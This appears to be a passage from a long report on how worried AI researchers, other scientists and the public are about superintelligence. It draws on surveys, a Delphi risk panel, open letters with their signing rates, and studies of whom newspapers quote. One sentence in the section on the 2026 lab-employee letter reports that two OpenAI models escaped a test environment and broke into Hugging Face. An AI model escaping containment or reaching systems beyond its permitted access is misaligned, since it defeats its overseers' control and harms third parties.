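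Foreign policy experts have answered broader questions. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal describe a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations about the world in 2035. Only 5% of the experts expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their main concerns included lost jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies' influence over their regulators. The experts could have given all these answers without having thought about superintelligence, and the published takeaways contain no figure for it.

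### Scientists in other fields

In June 2026 the journal Nature published a poll of 1,907 scientists in 75 countries. Nearly 48% felt negative towards AI, 30% felt positive and 22% were neutral. The poll was about AI in research, so the 48% figure does not measure concern about superintelligence. Nature asked how scientists felt about AI, whether it was good or bad for science, and how often they used it. BizPac Review (2026) reports that 63% thought the risks of using AI tools to analyse data and literature outweighed the benefits, while almost 60% believed they would fall behind without such tools.

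Experience with a research tool can push a person's view of superintelligence in either direction. One scientist told Nature that a language model he used to extract data from published articles had made mistakes. Such mistakes are a reason to feel negative about AI, but also to doubt that it will soon surpass humans at everything. A scientist whose model works well may feel positive about AI in the laboratory but uneasy about how fast it is improving. The people most worried about superintelligence could therefore be among the 30% who feel positive, the 48% who feel negative, or spread evenly across both.

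Survey results depend heavily on who is asked, even when the questions are about tools. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of their respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In Nature's poll, only 23% thought AI tools were having a positive effect on research. The first question was about the future and the second about the present, but the samples also differed. Liao and colleagues, who all have ties to OpenAI, surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, which scientists who had tried ChatGPT and disliked it had little reason to join.

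Surveys of single disciplines have the same limitation as Nature's poll. When the American Institute of Physics surveyed over 2,000 physical scientists in the summer of 2026, their top concern for the future was cuts to federal research spending, followed by public trust in science and by AI (McKenzie, 2026). A respondent who named AI may have been thinking of fabricated papers, lost jobs or the end of humanity. The Microbiology Society's *What do microbiologists think about artificial intelligence (AI)?* (2026) covers research, publishing, policy and regulation. It had only 63 responses, 79% of them from people who already use AI in their research.

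Neither result shows how many physicists or microbiologists take superintelligence seriously. The evidence on other disciplines is also indirect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about AI's economic effects, and Müller and Bostrom's survey included just 20 philosophers. Nature's overall figures don't separate neuroscientists from chemists. To learn whether AI researchers are more worried than any of these groups, somebody would have to ask random samples of each the same question about advanced AI.

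### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 people from a mix of professions over three rounds in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings with reasons, read the others' responses, and can then revise their own. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes the panel as AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

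The experts considered 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination and misaligned AI. For each, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design or the ability to copy itself. If everybody took pragmatic precautions, the average was still at least 5% for every risk.

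Catastrophe here includes events much milder than extinction, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with AI researchers' extinction estimates, though they look far more alarming. An event qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. A single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. False information received a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, though it is unlikely to wipe out humanity. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments, whose definition required about 800 million deaths, gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

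The published averages combine the professions, so they can't show whether the AI researchers on the panel were more worried than the policy advisers. The study does allow a rough comparison between specialists and the whole panel, because experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, while everyone chose the three risks that most concerned them. Dangerous capabilities tied for the highest average severity among those who rated it, but tied for fourth among the whole panel's concerns with 21.6%, behind weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth in the specialists' severity ratings. The first result might suggest that specialists rate their own danger higher, as the tournament's nuclear experts did for extinction, while the second might suggest the opposite. Neither is strong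 evidence, partly because severity and concern are different things.

The panel's experts were divided over which risks concerned them most. Only 26.8% of them put the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, in their top three. AI researchers in the London survey were similarly divided, although they could name only one worry each.

### AI specialists and the public

Comparisons with the public are better than comparisons between professions, because some surveys of researchers reuse questions from opinion polls. O'Donovan and colleagues took several questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. On one of these, 9% of researchers and 28% of the public said that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Among the researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw a balance, according to Tech Brew.

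The two groups differed more over benefits than over harms. About 36% of the British public said that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. When O'Donovan and colleagues had researchers choose from the public survey's list of possible harms, the top three were the same for both groups: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

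O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues, who questioned 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public. They used a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers.

| Type | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
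| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Judging by its name, the sceptical type probably consists of people who see high risks and low benefits. If so, about 50% of the scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks, a ratio of about 1.1, while the share of scientists who saw high risks without high benefits was only 0.4 times the public's share. The scientists may therefore have been no less aware of danger than the public, and more inclined to think that AI would be worth it.

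A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, which O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise, found something similar in the United States. The 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than US adults, but both groups wanted more regulation. Earlier research on other emerging technologies also found that the public generally saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a general difference between people who work on a new technology and people who have it introduced into their lives.

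The reliability of these comparisons depends partly on whether both groups answered the same question. The table shows whether they did for the main comparisons and for two more discussed in the next part.

| What people said | AI specialists | Public | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% (researchers in 92 countries, 2024) | 28% (UK, 2023) | Yes, a year apart |
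| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% (same survey) | 36% (UK, 2023) | Yes, a year apart |
| AI has high risks and high benefits | 40.9% (AI scientists) | 21.2% | Probably |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% (expert panel, 2026) | 42% (US, 2026) | Yes |
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% (Anthropic staff, 2026) | 39% (US, 2026) | Apparently |
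| AI should slow down, or is moving too fast | 35% (conference authors, 2023) | 64% (US, 2026) | No |

Even an identical question doesn't guarantee a fair comparison when the answers come from different years and countries.

### Expecting more and worrying less

Comparing specialists with the public suggests that people who expect AI to become very powerful are not necessarily the most afraid of it. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the experts' median date for AI that reliably completes day-long software tasks was seven years earlier than the public's, yet the experts were more likely to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country.

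The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports another survey of the same panel, conducted between May and June 2026. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would cause a major harm event, involving deaths, by 2050. Someone can expect this and still be optimistic about AI, just as someone can favour air travel while being certain that some planes will crash. Extinction is different because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits, which may be why general questions about risks and benefits reveal so little about views on superintelligence.

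Anthropic found an even wider gap in expectations. In surveys it ran in August 2026 and published in October, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed about how quickly it would improve. The staff are a selected group, because few people would join an AI company if they expected the technology to stall. Their expectations also don't show that they were relaxed about the danger. Jacob Coxon, for example, worked at Anthropic until he resigned with his warning.

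AI experts appear at least as worried as the public about extinction from AI. The tournament's median estimate of the probability of such an extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 2% among the public.

The public may be more negative overall because the harms they expect would affect their own lives more directly. Semafor reports a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade and only 6% expected it to increase them. Nearly four in ten thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which would require AI to be good at driving but not superintelligent.

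### One sentence, several audiences

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters have since put that sentence, word for word, to several groups, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collects the results. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of the 89 people analysed from the audience of the Harvard book talk in March 2026.

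Knowledge of AI doesn't easily explain the order, since the undergraduates probably knew more about AI than the average voter but agreed much less often. Timing doesn't easily explain it either, since AI improved between the first poll and the second. The audience's near-unanimity is unsurprising because its members had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

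The same audience was a selected group, and only ten of its 89 members called themselves experts. Before the talk, their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with the AI researchers' median of 5% on a nearly identical question. The Harvard version added that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Concern before the talk was unrelated to how much people had already heard about the arguments, as one would expect if the talk's title had attracted both worried newcomers and worried experts.

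Listening to the arguments affected these two groups differently. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Field found almost no effect from a short reading, but an hour with a persuasive speaker is a stronger treatment, and people who have just heard one may feel pressure to agree. The speaker, Nate Soares, also co-wrote the study. The samples are small, but non-specialists' opinions on extinction may be easier to change than experts' opinions. If so, a poll taken during a month of alarming news could overstate non-specialists' lasting concern.

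### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The same day, Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, cited a Politico poll in which most Americans thought that AI could destroy humanity. People can think this without thinking it likely. The median AI researcher, whose estimate is 5%, presumably agrees that it could happen, and the headline's "terrified" goes well beyond what the poll found.

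The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of US adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so the poll doesn't show that people wanted a slower pace because they feared losing control of AI.

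In the closest question put to AI researchers, the 2023 Expert Survey asked what rate of progress would make them most optimistic. Of those researchers, 39% chose faster progress, while only 8% of the public now think AI is moving too slowly. However, the questions are worded differently, and three years of rapid progress separate the answers, so researchers who wanted faster progress in 2023 may now think the pace is fast enough.

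In the survey that Sandle reported, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That would put researchers' views much closer to the public's, but only if the survey's respondents resemble the 2023 conference authors.

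## Who signs the open letters

People who sign an open letter are volunteers, often invited by the organisers, rather than a sample chosen by pollsters. Reporters still use signatures to gauge opinion. When employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement in July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described "a chilling consensus" among America's AI architects that progress may soon have to slow. At that point, about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, and the statement requested the means to slow down later rather than a slowdown itself.

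Three earlier texts had attracted similar publicity: a March 2023 call for a six-month pause, a May 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction, and an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Signers of the four texts endorsed quite different things.

### The six-month pause, March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 letter, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It gave a wide range of reasons, including propaganda, lost jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace us, so someone who cared only about jobs could sign as readily as someone who feared extinction.

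Anyone could add a name online, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute had personally approached researchers and people in industry weeks earlier and collected hundreds of signatures. Somebody then shared the letter on social media before its release, and people added false names. The institute admitted this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and said it had improved its checks and could vouch for the names at the top of the list. Under its general rules, signers confirm an email address, filters catch spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews each name. The label "verified" is only for people whom the staff have contacted directly or who have announced their signature in public.

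The letter's page shows 31,810 signatures, although Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 within two months. The institute may have deleted names that failed its checks. Nine days after publication, the institute had counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, but it gave no figure for AI researchers. Neither category is a good substitute, since a chief executive can run any kind of company and some of the professors taught law.

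Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why the early signers had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT, 143 people in total. Thirty-seven contributed, 21 of whom spoke to the students in person or on a call.

Hardly any of them signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signer had not read all of it. The signers wanted to alert the public, push regulators to act, or give companies an excuse to be careful. They worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the power of a few large firms, among other things. At least one, James Koppel, feared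 extinction and argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humanity was reason enough not to pursue it.

The study shows that a signature on this letter is weak evidence that the signer feared superintelligence, even for the experts who signed first. The opinion they all shared was that AI development was going too fast. The study had 37 volunteers, drawn from a pool that favoured one university, so it can't show what share of the signers feared superintelligence.

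### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named extinction as the risk and said that reducing it should be a global priority, but requested no specific action. Of the four texts, it gives the clearest evidence that a signer takes extinction from AI seriously, but no evidence of how likely they think it is. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both sign it.

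The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It also labelled nearly every signer as either an AI scientist or an "other notable figure", which comes closer to a count by occupation than anything available for the pause letter. Of the first 50 names the center displays, 29 are labelled as AI scientists and 21 as other notable figures. On a longer list from the center, 104 of the first 200 names (52%) are AI scientists. These counts cover only the names at the top, and several hundred people signed.

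The labels are also rough. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counts as an AI scientist, and so does a director of marketing science at Meta, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, does not. The other notable figures include philosophers, physicists, law professors, a former prime minister of Nepal and the musician Grimes.

Two of the AI scientists who signed, Bart Selman and Eric Horvitz, had sounded relaxed in 2015. They may have become more worried since. But Horvitz already thought then that the problem deserved some effort, so he could have signed without changing his mind.

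The press release noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the non-signers included Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist.

### A prohibition, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. It is the only one of the four texts that mentions superintelligence by name, and its introduction defines the term much as Bostrom did.

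People can sign the letter without believing that superintelligence is coming. Someone who thinks it is impossible loses nothing by agreeing to prohibit it, and the letter's introduction lists several other reasons for concern, including economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom.

Anyone could sign this statement too, and none of the published totals separates AI researchers from other signers. The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later put the number above 50,000. The statement's own site at one point showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's main site has since listed 134,015. The best-known signers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

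People who worry about superintelligence may still refuse to sign because they think a ban is unworkable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that shortly after the statement appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with investments of over $53 billion.

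Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answer this argument with a game-theoretic model. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would hit both. If they consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the prize for winning, each does best by pausing. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too, and if they consider it less bad still, both race. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, so for now the model gives the think tank's argument some support. They base the 15% partly on the Expert Survey of AI researchers, although the mean answer to that survey's main question was 9%.

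### Employees of frontier labs, July 2026

Only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned of a "real risk" that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond human understanding or control once AI systems automated AI research.

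The launch-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,134 people: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check the 267 who signed anonymously. The named signers include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as research scientists. Many give no job title, so readers cannot count the researchers from the list alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months later, also signed.

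A later copy of *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signers and displays 20 of them first. Seven of the 20 work at Anthropic, five at Google, three at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and two at smaller companies. At least 16 are founders, executives or heads of teams. They include Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, listed fifth, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, listed sixth. Neither was among the first 20 names when the letter had 1,171 signers, so the organisers must have moved them up the list. A reader who saw only the top names would conclude that most signers were industry leaders.

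The wording helped to attract signatures. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises the organisers for asking for preparation instead of action, for writing "pacing" instead of "pause", and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard book talk, complained about these choices. He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make readers think of today's security breaches, while many signers had in mind machines that could replace humanity. If both are right, the vague wording attracted more signatures but made each one less informative.

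Signers' comments show that they did not all mean the same thing by signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment, and those with strong opinions were probably the most likely to.

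Interviews by journalists are consistent with this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs a non-profit, guessed that many felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. One cause was a recent disclosure by OpenAI that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statement might have drawn fewer signatures in a quieter month.

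### What share of the staff signed

This is the only one of the four texts whose signing rate anyone can estimate, because only employees could sign it. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask divided each company's signatures by the number of its employees on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduced the results. The last column below compares each company's rate with the rate for all three, giving a representation ratio within this group.

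| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 1.0 |

The total had grown to 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and later reached 1,386. These three companies supplied 93% of the launch-day signatures. If that share held, they account for about 1,290 of the 1,386, or 4.9% of their staff.

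Several things could make the figure misleading. In the Google row, the signers come from anywhere in Google, including its cloud business, but the headcount covers only DeepMind, so DeepMind's true rate may be lower. Trask left out Meta, where the same problem would be much worse because most employees have nothing to do with AI. LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The headcounts also include sales and office staff. If researchers and engineers made up 40% of employees and supplied all the signatures, about 12% of them would have signed.

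Even a 12% signing rate would not measure the share of employees who are worried, because some may never have seen the statement, and others may share the concern but distrust the US government or fear for their careers. AI company employees can sign in large numbers. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter over the dismissal of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. But that dispute threatened their own jobs and company, and almost all of them had heard about it.

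The differences between companies are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about AI, which could explain its high rate. Its chief executive also signed the statement and the company endorsed it, so employees could sign safely, and some may have felt that their managers expected them to. OpenAI endorsed the statement too, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), but its signing rate was only a third of Anthropic's.

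So 5% is best read as a minimum for support for this particular request. The signers are more than a handful of dissidents, especially as they include chief scientists from several rival companies. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that there was "strong consensus". That may be true of the people who lead research at these companies, but the statement can't establish it for everyone else, because about 95% of the staff did not sign.

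### Why a list of names gives no ratio

None of these counts shows whether AI researchers are over-represented among people concerned about superintelligence. Only people at the companies could sign the July 2026 statement, so there is no other profession to compare AI researchers with. People in other professions could sign the earlier texts, but nobody knows how many people in each profession saw them.

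Invitations alone can make one group outnumber another on a list of signers. Suppose an organiser writes to 1,000 AI scientists and 500 people in other fields, and one in five of each group signs. Two thirds of the signers, 200 out of 300, will be AI scientists, even though both groups were equally willing to sign. An organiser with more contacts in philosophy might invite mostly philosophers, who would then outnumber the AI scientists even if nobody's opinions had changed. The even split at the top of the May 2023 list may therefore reflect the Center for AI Safety's contacts, or its wish to display a broad coalition, as much as any difference in concern.

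Better data on the signers would solve only part of the problem. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019), a study of rival letters among mathematicians, used paid workers to look up each signer's academic role and field, and then checked their work. Someone could do the same for the AI letters and replace the organisers' rough labels with consistent ones. That would give an accurate count of the AI researchers who signed, but it wouldn't show how many had the chance to sign.

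Missing names are also hard to interpret. A person may not have signed because she disagreed, disliked the organisers or never opened the email. Vardi signed a letter he mostly disagreed with, and others who mostly agreed with it may have declined because of one sentence.

### Company interests and present harms

Critics say the letters exaggerate the power of AI, which benefits the companies selling it, and distract from harms people already suffer. In March 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the pause letter "misleading" in the title of their reply and said it ignored the real risks.

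The Future of Life Institute answered that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and other present harms, and had supported laws and standards to reduce them. It saw no need to choose between these problems and future ones. The Center for AI Safety likewise wrote in its press release of May 2023 that society must address the harms people already feel, though its sentence about extinction does not mention them. Neither organisation could show that its letter hadn't drawn attention away from those harms.

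The criticism applies less well to the signers. Most of those who talked to Struckman and Kupiec were not predicting an apocalypse, and they shared many of their worries, such as misinformation and the power of large companies, with critics like Kapoor and Narayanan. Some people signed the pause letter because of the same present harms that others accused it of neglecting.

The pattern of signatures gives more support to the suspicion about company interests. The pause proposed in March 2023 would have cost the leading labs money, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who signed the letter calling for it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the sentence about extinction, which would cost them nothing. A reputation for building something powerful enough to cause extinction might even help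 them, and large firms can afford regulation that would ruin a small competitor.

A chief executive who considered the six-month pause implausible, as many people did according to Time, had an honest reason not to sign. The leaders' choices fit both this explanation and company interest. But company interest can't account for most of the signatures from universities. Of the 50 people displayed first under the May 2023 statement, 23 held university posts and 20 worked for companies that build AI models, with one person counted in both groups.

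Some signers saw nothing wrong with helping the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, told Struckman and Kupiec that the pause letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The Future of Life Institute thought the labs would welcome a pause if competition did not prevent them from stopping alone. Employees made the same argument in 2026, when many of them asked for an agreement binding all the companies at once.

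Others shared the critics' suspicion but signed anyway. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, but signed because he expected a mechanism invented during a crisis to be worse. It is hard to explain as marketing the statement by Swante Scholz of Google, who wrote that he worried his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

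## Whom newspapers quote about AI

Most people learn what AI researchers think from the people reporters quote, rather than from surveys or lists of signatories. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, believe this gives a false picture because the media give existential risk more prominence than researchers do. Media scholars have counted the sources in AI coverage and the risks that articles mention. They confirmed that reporters rely heavily on technology companies, but found less support for the idea that extinction dominates the news.

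### The first counts

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at the University of Oxford, published an early count in 2018. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets. Of the unique sources in that coverage, 33% came from industry and 17% were academics. In a press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the institute added that most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, and that 12% of articles referred to Elon Musk. (The release gives the 33% as a share of articles, which is a different quantity.)

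Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the company about its product, rather than ask an executive to forecast the future of humanity. The subjects reporters covered therefore probably explain much of whom they quoted.

The following year, the institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned, up to September 2019, the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 49 academics with ties to industry made up 16% of the sample but received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, they had around nine times as many mentions as the other academics. A statistical model that adjusted for citations, career length and other differences estimated that they had about 21 times as many in the United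 States and 35 times as many in Britain, though both estimates are very uncertain.

The model showed no relationship between how often other researchers cited an academic and how often the news mentioned them. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of these leading academics received none. Only 12 of the 300 had more than 30 mentions. Nine of those 12 had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers rather than computer scientists.

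Companies may make their researchers famous, since they have large press offices that many universities can't match. But companies also hire researchers who are already famous, and the Reuters Institute acknowledged that it could not separate the two explanations with its data. Both studies also cover a period at least three years before ChatGPT, when the press covered AI mostly as a feature of consumer products.

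### Newer counts

Elite American newspapers quoted companies just as readily in the early 2020s. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. About 75% of the articles cited somebody from a company, and 64% cited a researcher, programmer or other expert who did not work for one.

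Vicsek and colleagues also recorded whether sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, as a university researcher or a salesperson might. Of the articles whose sources all had a stake, 71% were mainly positive, compared with only 12% of those whose sources had none. The sources may not have caused the whole difference, because a reporter who sets out to expose a faulty product will look for critics. Reporters also sometimes supplied the criticism themselves, and 21% of the articles that quoted only sources with a stake were mainly negative.

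Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in The New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. A web summary of the same research, *Selective Perspectives*, gives the share from civil society organisations as 6% and lists Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as people the Times frequently covered. Barakat also noticed that articles called people from companies "AI experts", but one described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert".

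The sample covered one newspaper over three months and included business and legal news, such as an article about a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a group that studies online hate. The 67% therefore measures who appears in stories that involve AI, not just whom reporters ask about its dangers.

A larger German study found a much more even balance. In *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026) searched ten newspapers and magazines for articles about systems such as ChatGPT from November 2022 to April 2024. They found 1,247 appearances by people commenting on these systems. Companies accounted for 30.1% of them and scientific organisations for 29.8%. When Lüders and colleagues grouped scientists whose research depended on companies or other interested organisations with the companies, the shares became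 34.4% for companies and 25.5% for scientific organisations.

The German figures also show that a few powerful voices dominated only to a limited extent. Musk appeared 33 times and Altman 32, but together they made up only about 5% of all appearances. Of the 860 or so individuals, 83% appeared just once. The remaining 17% accounted for 43% of appearances, a much weaker concentration than the Reuters Institute found among British and American academics. The samples are very different, though, because the German one included teachers, novelists and politicians who had commented on ChatGPT.

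Unusually, Lüders and colleagues classified people by what they know as well as by where they work. People who build language models made up 24% of all appearances, those who study how the models work 12%, and those who assess the consequences, such as ethicists and lawyers, 15%. So at most a little over a third of the appearances came from people who could be called AI researchers. Even that is too high, because the coders counted Altman as a builder for running OpenAI. The two coders agreed on these categories only well enough to support tentative conclusions.

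Until spring 2023, the German press mostly quoted people who used ChatGPT or were affected by it but had no special knowledge of it. In April, the month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, builders rose to 35% of appearances and assessors to 18%, while ordinary users fell to 15%. Lüders and colleagues suspect that the letter prompted this temporary change. If so, open letters make headlines and also lead reporters to look for experts.

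The table compares these counts with one that Lüders and colleagues cite, by Chuan and colleagues (2019), which covered 399 articles in American newspapers.

| Count | Coverage | What the percentages are shares of | Companies | Researchers or other experts outside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, published 2018 | Sources | 33% | 17% (academics) |
| Chuan and colleagues | US newspapers, published 2019 | Articles | 65% | 29% (researchers) |
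| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles | 75% | 64% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, 2022–24 | Appearances | 30% | 30% (scientists, some with company ties) |
| Barakat | The New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the other 33% |

Much of the variation comes from what each study counts. An article that quotes one executive and three professors counts as an article with a company source, although only a quarter of its sources are from a company. The 75% and the 30% could therefore come from fairly similar journalism. Barakat's 67% is a share of people, so the difference from the German figure is probably real, and it may arise because most of the companies making news are American.

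None of these scholars sorted sources by their opinion of superintelligence, and a person's employer does not reliably indicate that opinion. Musk and Altman are businessmen who have warned about AI, and Lüders and colleagues open their article with some of those warnings. A newspaper that quotes mostly people from companies could be printing product promotion, predictions of catastrophe, or both from the same person.

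### How often the news mentions extinction

By 2023 some scientists thought the press was giving AI catastrophe too much space. In an editorial that year, the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today, and called narratives about existential risk fearmongering. Price (2023), a philosopher who used to help run a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, objected in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the editorial was too dismissive of long-term risks and that good regulation has to deal with both present and long-term ones.

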